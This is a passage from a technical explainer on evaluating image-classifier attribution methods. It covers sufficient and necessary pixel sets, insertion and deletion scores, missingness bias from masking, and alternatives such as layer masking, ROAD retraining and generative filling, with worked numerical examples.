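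The size of the mask depends on λ₁, which has no obviously correct value. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) replace the size penalty with a fixed area. They find the best smooth mask for each of several areas, then pick the smallest area that keeps the network's response above a chosen level. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, this removes the sensitivity to the penalty's weight. The user still has to choose the level, but a minimum response is easier to interpret than λ₁.

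A soft mask must also be converted to a definite set of pixels. If a classifier recognises a dog whose pixels are kept at 40% strength, rounding every 0.4 down to 0 may change the decision that the soft mask preserved. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam reduce this problem by treating each mask value as the probability that the pixel stays. At each of 1,000 steps, they draw 10 random masks whose values are almost all 0 or 1, and average the classifier's scores. Their objective is the weighted sum of the sufficiency and necessity gaps from the previous section, plus penalties for the mask's size and raggedness.

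### Insertion and deletion scores

Researchers often compare two rankings of the same pixels using the insertion and deletion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. For insertion, they start with a blurred image and restore the pixels from most to least important. For deletion, they start with the full image and replace the pixels in the same order with a constant value. In both cases, they record the classifier's confidence in the original class as the pixels change, and the score is the area under the resulting curve.

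Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.90 in "dog", and we restore or remove a fifth of the pixels at a time:

| Pixels restored or removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence during insertion | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Confidence during deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

To find the area, we average the confidence at the two ends of each step, add up the five averages and multiply by the step width, 0.2. This gives 0.2 × (0.27 + 0.65 + 0.86 + 0.93 + 0.92) = 0.726 for insertion and 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.425 + 0.175 + 0.07 + 0.03) = 0.29 for deletion. A good ranking makes the confidence rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so it has a high insertion area and a low deletion area.

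Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacements for the insertion and deletion curves because each replacement has its own problem. Restoring an oval patch on a plain background creates sharp edges that can make the picture look like a balloon, and a blurred background reduces this problem. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Scores therefore depend on the replacement as well as on how the method ranks the pixels.

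The scores also depend on the classifier's confidence on the full image. Chockler and colleagues correct for this by dividing by that confidence, which turns the 0.726 above into 0.81. The corrected insertion score can exceed 1 if the least important pixels lower the confidence. If the confidence on the full image in the example were 0.60 and the rest of the curve were unchanged, the area would be 0.696 and the corrected score 1.16.

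Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods on ImageNet photographs, using the same greedy step to extract a sufficient set from every ranking. GradientSHAP, one of the methods, uses the network's gradients to estimate each pixel's Shapley value. These are some of the averages for ResNet50:

| Ranking method | Sufficient set, share of image | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
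| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Methods with small sets also have high insertion scores here, as expected, because a ranking that restores the class early improves both. GradientSHAP has by far the best deletion score but the largest sets, and Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

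Each score averages over a whole curve, so neither tests a particular set. A sufficient set corresponds to one point on a curve like the insertion curve, where the classifier first predicts the original class again. Two rankings can have the same score and give sets of quite different sizes.

### How large the sets are

Kelly and Chockler measured set sizes for ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t. They used about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and the PascalVOC and ECSSD collections, and replaced hidden pixels with black. With ReX's ranking, sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, compared with about 14% for LIME's. Grad-CAM's average depended heavily on the network. It was about 2,561 pixels (roughly 5% of the image) on ResNet50 and 30,465 (roughly 61%) on Swin_t.

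A large set can therefore result from a poor ranking, even when the network needed little of the picture. ReX found far smaller sets for the same networks, so most of the pixels in Grad-CAM's sets for Swin_t were unnecessary. Set size also depends on the network. In experiments by Chockler and colleagues, ReX's sufficient sets for ImageNet averaged 3.3% of the image on ResNet50 and 16.9% on ViT, which has a different design.

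Kelly and Chockler also looked for complete sets that reproduced the original confidence. These sets covered about 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. Set sizes differed much less between rankings here than for sufficient sets, so a method's advantage in finding the first few useful pixels is weak evidence of how well it ranks the rest.

Some of these pixels may be included only to lower the confidence to its original value, so it doesn't follow that half of a typical image supports the classifier's decision. For the washbasin photograph described earlier, matching the original confidence required 82% of the image. The sizes also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 28% of the image for ReX.

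### What the classifier sees in the leftover image

After hiding a complete set, Kelly and Chockler recorded how the network classified the rest of the image. For a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 changed its answer to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The hidden pixels included the muzzle, so the network seems to have used it to tell kinds of monkey apart, while the rest of the image still held enough evidence for a monkey. Similarly, "ladybug" became "leaf beetle" and "washbasin" became "toilet seat".

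Some changes were much larger. MobileNet had wrongly labelled one photograph "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, and when the complete set was removed, the label changed to "moped" with a confidence of 0.13. Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original mistake may explain the large change.

They measured the distance between the two classes by counting steps in ImageNet's hierarchy, a family tree of classes in which the two monkeys are close together. They describe the distances as generally not large, with a maximum of 24. To judge whether these distances are small, we would need the typical distance between two random classes. The leftover class is also only the network's best guess from a fixed list, and the black area may have influenced that guess.

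### Sufficient sets that miss a haemorrhage

The difference between sufficient and necessary sets matters in practice in medicine. Bharti and colleagues studied the bleeding-detection network described earlier using 752,803 brain scans that radiologists had labelled for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They chose 20 scans in which the network had detected bleeding and applied four existing attribution methods, including GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients. They turned each attribution map into sets by rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 and keeping the pixels above each of a series of cut-offs. They also optimised soft masks for sufficiency, for necessity, and for both together.

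Many of the existing methods found sufficient sets at cut-offs below 0.1, but none found necessary sets. The masks optimised for sufficiency were not necessary either. They marked only one or two of the haemorrhages in each scan. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set contained only the bleeding on the left, while the necessary set covered both sides. A doctor who took the sufficient set for a map of the bleeding would have missed the haemorrhages on the right.

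The masks optimised for both properties were larger than the sufficient ones and nearly identical to the necessary ones. This fits the theory, since a set that includes every haemorrhage will usually be sufficient as well as necessary.

The comparison favours the optimised masks, because Bharti and colleagues built them to do well on the same two measures used for scoring. The test was also small, with twenty scans and one network. But they found the same pattern in 100 photographs of smiling people, where many existing methods found sufficient sets and none reliably found necessary ones. We would also expect this result from methods that only rank pixels, because a ranking can put one haemorrhage at the top without showing how many more pixels are needed to include the last.

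### Adding a statistical guarantee

The methods so far search for a set separately for each image. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, by Alkhatib and Lowry, instead learns one cut-off from a collection of images and applies it to new ones. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns past errors into a guarantee about future cases. For a confidence level of 95%, it works as follows:

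1. Compute an attribution map for each image in a calibration collection, which the classifier did not see during training.
2. For each image, find the highest cut-off at which the pixels scoring above it are enough to keep the original class.
3. Choose a common cut-off that is low enough for about 95% of the calibration images. With 999 images, at least 949 must have an individual cut-off as high as the common one.
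4. For a new image, keep every pixel that scores at or above the common cut-off and replace the rest with a fixed value.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are drawn independently from the same source. The new image's own cut-off is then equally likely to take any place in the ordering, so it has about a 5% chance of being below the common cut-off. In the other 95% of cases, the method keeps all the pixels that were enough at the image's own cut-off, and usually some more.

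Alkhatib and Lowry conclude that the kept pixels preserve the class with a probability of at least 95%. This does not follow if the classifier is not monotonic, because the additional pixels can change the class, as they did for the ladybug. In their tests with FastSHAP, a network trained to produce attribution maps quickly, the pixel sets preserved the class for only 84.8% of test images from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and 86.9% of those from a collection of animal photographs. Sets of superpixels came closer to 95%, with 96.0% and 93.0%.

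Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the average over many images and does not give the chance of success for a particular one. It may fail if the new images come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner. It also does not ensure that the sets are necessary or small, and a set that covers almost the whole image explains very little, even though it reliably preserves the class. At the 95% level, FastSHAP's pixel sets covered an average of 19% of the image for photographs of dogs and cats, but more than 99% for a collection of flowers.

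Raising the confidence level makes the sets larger. On Imagenette, raising it from 85% to 99% increased the average pixel set from 11% of the image to 80%, while the share of images that kept their class rose from 77.7% to 96.4%. Anyone who can run the classifier can easily check whether a particular set is sufficient, and add pixels if it is not. Calibration is more useful when there are many images to explain, because a single cut-off replaces a separate search for each one.

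## Why hiding pixels is a weak test of necessity, and how removal can be improved

Every pixel in an image file must have a value, so every program described so far removes pixels by replacing them, usually with black, grey or a blur. A set of pixels passes the sufficiency test if the classifier still picks the original class out of 1,000 when most of the picture has been replaced, and the damage this does to the picture usually makes passing harder. The same kind of damage makes the necessity test easier to pass, because the classifier only has to switch to any of the other 999 classes when the set is replaced. Passing the necessity test is therefore weaker evidence of what the classifier relied on than passing the sufficiency test.

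### Small changes can flip the label

A classifier's label can change while most of the evidence for the original label stays visible. In the photograph of a dog with a guitar that Ribeiro and colleagues used, "electric guitar" scored 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. If hiding a few pixels moved 0.05 from "electric" to "acoustic", the scores would be 0.27 and 0.29. The label would change, so those pixels would count as a necessary set.

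A search for the smallest necessary set of pixels also resembles a search for an adversarial example. Hiding allows less freedom, because the search can choose which pixels to change but not their new values. Even so, there are about 10^312 ways to pick 100 pixels from a 224 by 224 image. A search that favors small sets may therefore find pixels that happen to change the classifier's output when hidden, instead of pixels that show the object.

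Quite small edits to an image can change a medical classifier's diagnosis. The program in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* starts with a brain scan that a classifier labels tumour-free and finds the most similar scan that it labels as showing a tumour. It takes pixel values from a complete set for the tumour scan, then moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the first scan towards those values until the label changes. This worked for 85% of the scans with a limit of 0.2 on a measure of structural difference, where 0 means identical images. The edit does not have to look like a tumour, which the paper presents as an advantage because an auditor would want to know that a medically meaningless change can produce a diagnosis.

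That reply works if the question is how easily the classifier changes its output, but it doesn't show that the changed pixels were the reason for the original label. The averaged definition of necessity is a stricter test because it requires the score to fall to its baseline, and 0.27 for "electric guitar" is probably far above that. But adversarial changes can also push a score close to zero, so the stricter threshold makes meaningless passes harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

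### Neighbouring pixels repeat one another

Suppose 100 pixels of white fur on the husky's muzzle all carry the same evidence, and the classifier outputs "dog" whenever at least 5 of them are visible. Hiding any one pixel leaves 99, so the label stays the same. An attribution map that scored each pixel by hiding it alone would be zero everywhere, even though the classifier uses only the fur.

Any 5 of these pixels form a minimal sufficient set. To change the label, we have to leave at most 4 visible, so a minimal necessary set has 96 pixels. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose those 96 pixels, and no reason to prefer any one of them. In general, if n pixels repeat the same evidence and any k of them are enough, the minimal sufficient sets have k pixels and the minimal necessary sets have n − k + 1.

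Kelly and Chockler found that sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image, while complete sets covered about 53%. Repetition probably explains part of this gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the complete sets also had to reproduce the original confidence.

The definition of necessity gives the right answer in the fur example, since the classifier keeps its label until 96 pixels are gone. A large necessary set can also be what a user needs, as it was for the brain scans in which only the necessary sets covered every haemorrhage. But such a set is hard to find. If a search checks only the label, the first 95 removals provide no guidance, and by the time the label changes, so much of the image is missing that the damage itself may have caused the change.

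### Damage to the image can change the label

Blacking out pixels can push predictions towards classes unrelated to the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more squares, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, the model's predictions were largely irrelevant to the original picture.

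In one example from Jain and colleagues, ResNet-50 stopped recognising a flatworm whether they hid the most important squares, the least important ones or a random selection. Its new predictions were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". By the causal definition, all three sets were necessary for "flatworm", including the one chosen as least important.

This bias also affects attribution maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and found that the top-ranked squares agreed across colours hardly more than they would in random maps. The researchers then hid the squares ranked highest by each of four sources: LIME on the same network, LIME on a second copy trained from a different random start, LIME on a network of another design, and a random ranking. Hiding the squares changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four,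 so this necessity test could not distinguish an explanation of the network from a random ranking.

The bias can favour one diagnosis over another. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". Blacking out irrelevant areas changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. For this classifier, regions therefore pass the necessity test for "tumour" and the sufficiency test for "healthy" too easily.

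To measure the bias, they compare how often the classifier assigns each class before and after random masking. If p(c) is the share of complete images assigned to class c, and q(c) the share of masked images, the bias is

Σ q(c) · log(q(c)/p(c)), summed over the classes.

The bias is zero when the classifier gives each label to the same share of complete and masked scans. If it labels half of the complete scans "tumour" but only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching in each direction. It can also count a correct response as bias, because a random mask sometimes covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift persists when the masks avoid the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

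The pattern of the holes matters as well as their number. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed parts of ImageNet photographs in different orders and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve. A low area means that accuracy fell quickly. They compared black and grey with layer masking, their own method for keeping the network from processing the hidden area:

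| Replacement | Squares, random order | Squares, most important first | Superpixels, random order | Superpixels, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.347 | 0.200 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.418 | 0.234 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.542 | 0.294 |

When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered squares of an image with black or grey, removing random squares harmed the classifier's predictions more than removing the most important ones. They explain that scattered squares look like a maze, while the important squares tend to lie together and leave a single hole. With superpixels, or with squares removed by layer masking, removing the most important parts did more harm, as expected.

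Chockler and colleagues reply that a partly covered picture is a valid input, since real objects often stand in front of one another. They placed black patches on ImageNet photographs and ran ReX on the patched images. For ResNet50, 97% of the average explanation lay outside the patch, so the network was mostly not using the patch as evidence. However, they had placed each patch where it did not change the label. The experiment therefore shows that some black patches are harmless, but not how often a patch misleads the network.

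### The outline of a mask can give the object away

If we black out exactly the pixels that show a pair of sunglasses, we leave a black shape that still looks like sunglasses. The classifier may keep its label because of the outline, and those pixels will then fail the necessity test even if they contained all the original evidence.

To measure how much a mask's outline helps the classifier, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the labelled objects in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's accuracy. They then cut each mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and measured the accuracy again. The rearranged mask covers the same area with the same colour but no longer has the object's shape, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the outline helps. Of the replacement methods they compared, layer masking depended least on the outline on average. For sunglasses and obelisks,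 accuracy fell much less with grey or black than with layer masking, partly because many of these objects are already grey or black.

The colour of a mask can also mislead the classifier. With a black mask, ResNet-50 often misclassified prairie grouse as black grouse, and it also mistook bee eaters for kites or vultures. A mask's colour can therefore make unnecessary evidence look necessary, while its outline can have the opposite effect. These errors need not cancel out, so averaging over many images does not remove them.

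A mask with a simpler shape, such as a rectangle, would hide the outline, but it might also cover the nose and ears next to the sunglasses. A rectangle can also look like a box or a crate. Removing scattered pixels leaves no recognisable outline, but the holes may cause the kind of damage that Jain and colleagues found.

### What deletion scores measure

Deletion scores, which reward a ranking if confidence falls quickly when its top pixels are hidden, inherit these problems. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) tested deletion and insertion scores by building maps that score well but are hard to read. Their method, SHAPE, adapts RISE to measure necessity. RISE scores a pixel by averaging the confidence over random masks that leave it visible. SHAPE instead averages the change in confidence over masks that hide it.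 Chowdhury and colleagues made 6,000 masks by enlarging 7 by 7 grids in which each cell had a 10% chance of staying visible.

| Network and score | SHAPE | RISE | GradCAM++ | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.209 | 0.223 |
| ResNet101, insertion | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.701 | 0.687 |
| ResNet101, deletion | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
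| VGG16, insertion | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.642 | 0.614 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beat GradCAM and its variant GradCAM++ on both scores for all three networks, and did about as well as RISE. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues judged most of SHAPE's maps unintelligible. Many had blotches all over the picture, even far from the object. Chowdhury's team concludes that people need to help evaluate explanations until researchers find scores that match human judgement.

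The similarity between SHAPE and RISE is no coincidence. Let R be a pixel's RISE score, p the chance that a mask leaves the pixel visible, F the average confidence over all masks, and f the confidence on the full image. The average confidence when the pixel is hidden is then (F − pR)/(1 − p). If SHAPE measures the drop in confidence, the pixel's SHAPE score is

f − (F − pR)/(1 − p).

Only R varies from pixel to pixel, so with the same masks and no sampling error, SHAPE and RISE rank the pixels in the same order. Defining importance by necessity instead of sufficiency doesn't change the ranking, because SHAPE averages the effect of hiding one pixel under random masks and does not test which pixels change the decision when hidden together. With p = 0.1, differences between pixels are also only a ninth as large in SHAPE as in RISE, so chance differences in how often each pixel was hidden may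 explain some of the blotches.

The experiment shows that a map can do well on both scores without being readable, though Chowdhury and colleagues relied on their own reading of the maps, with no user study. It doesn't show that the map is wrong, because, as Carter and colleagues argue, a faithful explanation of a network that uses strange patterns should look strange.

Chockler and colleagues object to deletion scores for a different reason. In one of their examples, a photograph of a starfish has a good insertion score of 0.97 but a fairly poor deletion score of 0.32. ReX's map for the photograph has four peaks, each containing a separate set of pixels that is sufficient for "starfish", so the model's confidence stays high until most of the evidence at all four is gone. A photograph of a bison, whose map has only one peak, had a deletion score of 0.1. Chockler and colleagues argue that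 a low deletion score describes how the model handles a particular kind of image, not how good the explanation is.

Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, show the problem with a very simple model. It has three inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs the larger of the first two, so the third is irrelevant. Setting just one of the first two to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Suppose ranking A orders the inputs first, third, second, and ranking B orders them third, second, first. Only A starts with an input that matters, but deletion scores the two equally because the output stays at 1 until all three inputs are gone. Insertion scores A higher because A restores the output after one step, while B needs two.

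Chockler and colleagues' argument explains why the starfish and the bison have different deletion scores under the same method, but it explains less about why two methods differ on the same image. For ResNet50, GradientSHAP's average deletion score was 0.10 and ReX's was 0.34. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a map can get a low score if it ranks pixels almost at random after the first sufficient set, because deleting them in that order breaks up the other evidence. The finding that random squares did more damage than important ones makes this plausible, although that experiment used squares and GradientSHAP ranks single pixels. A low deletion score alone doesn't show whether a method found the evidence quickly or made an effective pattern of holes.

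### The case for pixels

Chockler and colleagues defend using pixels because classifiers process data, not the things the data represents. Hiding half a dog's eye is therefore a legitimate test of the classifier, even though nobody could remove half an eye from a real dog without changing anything else. They make an exception for networks said to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to choose the class. Treating pixels as independent might give inaccurate results for these networks.

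Pixels also require no assumption about how to divide the image. LIME first uses an algorithm to divide the image into regions, and Chockler and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which LIME's results were worse because the regions had no medical meaning. If a network uses a thin line of pixels along the edge of a scan, a pixel-based method can find it, whereas a region might combine that line with tissue the network ignores.

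This is a strong argument for pixels as the units of a sufficient set, since anyone can check that a set is enough to produce the label against a given background, but it is less convincing for necessity. Pixels avoid assumptions about how the image divides up, but replacing them with black or grey assumes that those values give the classifier no information. The experiments with masks suggest that this is often false.

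### Better ways to remove pixels

Several methods keep the pixels as units and change only how they are removed. They differ in cost, and also in the question they answer:

| Method of removal | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or a plain colour | Does the label survive this particular edit? | Almost nothing to run, but the answer depends on the edit |
| Generated content | Does the label survive a plausible alternative picture? | A second model, whose habits affect the answer |
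| Sampling from the conditional distribution | How much does the visible part reveal about the class? | An accurate generator and many samples for each mask |
| Retraining on masked images | Can a new classifier manage with what is left? | Training, sometimes dozens of times |
| Leaving patches out of the computation | What does the network output without any values from this area? | Access to the network's internals |

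#### Plain colours and blur

Grey fill did better than black in all of Balasubramanian and Feizi's accuracy tests, but much worse than layer masking when they removed random squares. Sridhar and colleagues found that filling with the average colour gave inconsistent results across datasets.

Blur removes only some of the information, which keeps the picture closer to an ordinary photograph but also weakens the test. If a network can still recognise a blurred muzzle, its output will not change, even if the muzzle is the only thing it uses. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that such partial edits measure how sensitive a network is to small changes rather than how much it relies on an area.

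#### Generated content

A generative model can fill the hidden area with something that suits the rest of the picture. This avoids obvious holes, but the model may put back what we meant to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi observe that if we hide a dog's snout, the most likely replacement is another snout. Removing the whole dog makes this less likely, but then the unit is an object rather than a set of pixels.

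*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that generative methods explain one black box with another. If the label changes, the classifier may have responded to the missing evidence or to something the generator added. The paper compared its own edits with those of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The GAN's images were much more similar to one another than the original scans were, which suggests that it had learned one standard change and applied it to every patient. The GAN was turning healthy scans into diseased ones, but a generator that fills holes could also learn one standard filling.

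#### Sampling from the conditional distribution

Instead of using one filling, we can draw many from the conditional distribution, which gives each possible content of the hidden area its probability given the visible part. We then average the classifier's scores. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves what this measures for an ideal classifier, one whose score equals the true probability of the class. A set S is necessary, to within the chosen tolerance, if

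P(class | pixels outside S) ≈ P(class).

By this test, S is necessary if the rest of the picture gives almost no information about the class. This definition is clear, but it depends on the data as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier detects smiles using only the mouth. If we hide the mouth and the generator fills in a smile based on the cheeks and eyes, the average score stays high. The mouth then counts as unnecessary, even though the classifier uses nothing else. S would pass the test only if it also included the cheeks and eyes, which the classifier ignores.

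Bharti and colleagues tried this on CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity faces. They trained a ResNet18 network to detect smiles with about 94% accuracy. They trained a second network to draw the masks, because searching for a mask separately for each photograph can pick up accidental patterns. Regenerating the mouth alone brought the smile back. But when they regenerated the whole necessary set, including the dimples and eyes, about half of the new faces had no smile, and the classifier predicted "not smiling" for those.

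The averaged definition requires the score to fall to its baseline, not to zero. If about half of the faces in the collection are smiling, a generator with no information about the expression should produce a smile about half the time. The result, in which half of the faces still smiled, is then close to what we would expect when the evidence is gone. With a grey patch, the classifier might have labelled every face "not smiling", which would look more decisive but could reflect only its response to grey patches.

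The experiment does not show whether the classifier itself used the dimples and eyes. They may have been part of the necessary set because they helped the generator predict the mouth. To test this, one could keep the mouth fixed, alter only the eyes and dimples, and see whether the classifier's score changes.

The theorem needs the true conditional distribution, and Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that learning and sampling from an accurate one is demanding for large images. In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) resample real inputs that resemble the original in the features under study, instead of training a generator. They want to distinguish features that look equally unimportant when hidden. Their example is a model that outputs 1 only if the first of three numbers exceeds the second by more than 1.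 With the input (1, 1, 1), setting any of the numbers to 0 leaves the output at 0, so the first number looks as irrelevant as the third, which the model ignores. Trying the edits on similar inputs can reveal the difference, because changing the first number sometimes changes the output and changing the third never does. The edits still use a fixed replacement value, so this method does not remove missingness bias for images.

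#### Retraining on masked images

A classifier that has seen many masked pictures during training should be less confused by them. Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Sara Hooker and colleagues developed, uses this idea to compare attribution methods:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited images and measure its accuracy.
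4. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods.

If a new classifier trained on images without certain pixels is much less accurate, those pixels held information that the rest of the image did not. This is only weak evidence of whether the original classifier used them. Suppose the original relied only on a dog's ears. A new classifier trained on pictures without ears could learn to recognise muzzles and be just as accurate, so the ears would look unimportant.

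Retraining also makes the outline problem worse, because the new classifier can learn what the masks look like. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the edited image. They show that

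I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information about the class in the edited image, which limits the new classifier's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The last term corrects for the second, but only to the extent that the mask's location can't be inferred from the edited image.

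Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose both sides are equally likely and an attribution method finds the object perfectly. If we black out the object, the remaining pixels don't reveal its side, but the position of the black patch does. The sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the new classifier can be right every time, so ROAR would give this perfect attribution method a terrible score. If a seamless filling concealed the patch, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the new classifier could only guess.

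They therefore propose ROAD (remove and debias), which estimates the hidden pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise to make the mask's edges harder to find. They found that with this filling, skipping retraining didn't change the results much and reduced computation by up to 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), another successor to ROAR, also identifies the link between mask and label as a flaw in the original test, and describes ROAD's filling as an effective way to break it.

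The repair may be incomplete. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed finished attribution maps without using the classifier again. In most comparisons, this lowered the average accuracy under ROAD, which counts as an improvement when the most important pixels are removed first. Because smoothing cannot add information about the classifier, the paper concludes that the shape of the removed area still affects the score. But smoothing may also improve the ranking by averaging out noise, so the drop in accuracy supports the paper's conclusion but does not prove it.

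Researchers still use ROAD as a check on ordinary insertion and deletion. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a new attribution method and reports ROAD scores for three classifiers, along with separate measures of whether the maps fall on the object. Its ROAD scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.003 across three random seeds, which shows that the test is repeatable but not that it is unbiased.

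Retraining only once, with random masks, takes less computation. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out at random, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Hiding unimportant squares then changed far fewer predictions, and LIME's explanations of the network did better than random ones. But these explanations describe the retrained network, so they apply to the network in use only if its developers trained it this way from the start. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches handled large grey areas well but still used the outline of the mask for some classes, including sunglasses.

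#### Leaving patches out of the computation

Some networks can leave out the hidden area instead of filling it with a value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a collection, each labelled with its position. Jain and colleagues removed patches instead of painting them black. The network's predictions stayed spread over many classes, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the original. Removing the patches that LIME ranked as most important also changed the predictions faster than removing random patches did, and LIME's explanations no longer depended on the choice of a fill colour.

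This works only for whole patches and only for networks of this kind. The positions of the remaining patches still reveal the outline in principle, although training on complete images does not reward a network for learning to use it.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and needs a number at every position. Layer masking adapts such a network without retraining it. At each layer, it tracks which positions are hidden, fills a narrow border inside the hidden area with averages of the visible neighbours, and sets the rest of that area to zero. The border prevents the filters from reacting to a sharp edge. Near the end, the network averages over all positions, and layer masking rescales this average to make up for the hidden ones. With half of the squares removed, ResNet-50 was still more than 70% accurate.

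Layer masking also improved LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi used LIME to rank the squares in each of 512 photographs by importance, then covered the top 20 with grey. Accuracy fell to 33% when LIME had used layer masking to rank the squares, compared with 61% when it had used grey and 70% when it had used black. Unlike dropping patches from a transformer, layer masking can hide single pixels.

#### Correcting the output

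If the network's internals are out of reach, its output scores may still be available. Sridhar and colleagues correct these scores without changing the masked image or the network. Their method, MCal, multiplies the raw scores by a matrix and adds a constant for each class. They choose the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's original prediction for the complete image. This requires fitting only 6 numbers for two classes, but would require 1,001,000 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and they warn that a correction with so many numbers may simply memorise its training examples.

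MCal often reduced missingness bias more than mean colour, retraining or changes to the network's design did, although retraining did better on the brain scans. However, MCal learns to restore the original label even when the mask has covered the tumour, because its training does not distinguish masks that removed evidence from masks that only damaged the picture. In a necessity test, this could make a necessary set look unnecessary.

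### What a better replacement cannot fix

Retraining or leaving patches out removes much of the damage that masks cause, and a seamless filling hides most of the outline. These repairs help much less with repeated evidence. In the fur example, even a classifier that perfectly ignores black pixels outputs "dog" until 96 of the 100 pixels are hidden. A good generator makes the necessary set larger. If it can rebuild the fur from a single visible pixel, we have to hide all 100, and perhaps the collar too, since a collar suggests a dog.

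Filling the removed area with realistic content rules out some of the strange patterns that an adversarial search could exploit, but a trivial edit can still change the label when two classes have nearly equal scores. Requiring a large fall in the original class's score deals with these near ties, whatever content fills the area.

Both remaining problems are worse when the units are small. With 50,176 pixels to choose from, a search has many chances to find a combination that disrupts the classifier by accident, and it can easily leave a few scattered pixels that repeat the evidence it removed. If the whole muzzle is one unit, hiding it removes all 100 pixels of fur at once.

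## Using regions as units: grids, superpixels and segmentation models

Most algorithms that draw regions do not identify object parts, so they may split a muzzle into three pieces or join it to the background. The choice of regions therefore determines which evidence a test can remove together.

### Four ways to draw regions

The simplest division is a regular grid. A 7 by 7 grid cuts a 224 by 224 image into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide. The squares are placed without regard to what the picture shows, so a grid line may run through the middle of an eye. Chockler et al. point out that searching for sufficient sets takes much less computation with a fixed grid, but the search can miss some of them.

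SLIC, which Radhakrishna Achanta and colleagues published in 2012, makes superpixels of roughly similar size. Shukla outlines how it works:

1. Place a chosen number of centres evenly across the image.
2. Assign each pixel to the centre closest to it in colour and position.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the regions settle.

The distance in step 2 is

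√(c² + m² · (p/s)²),

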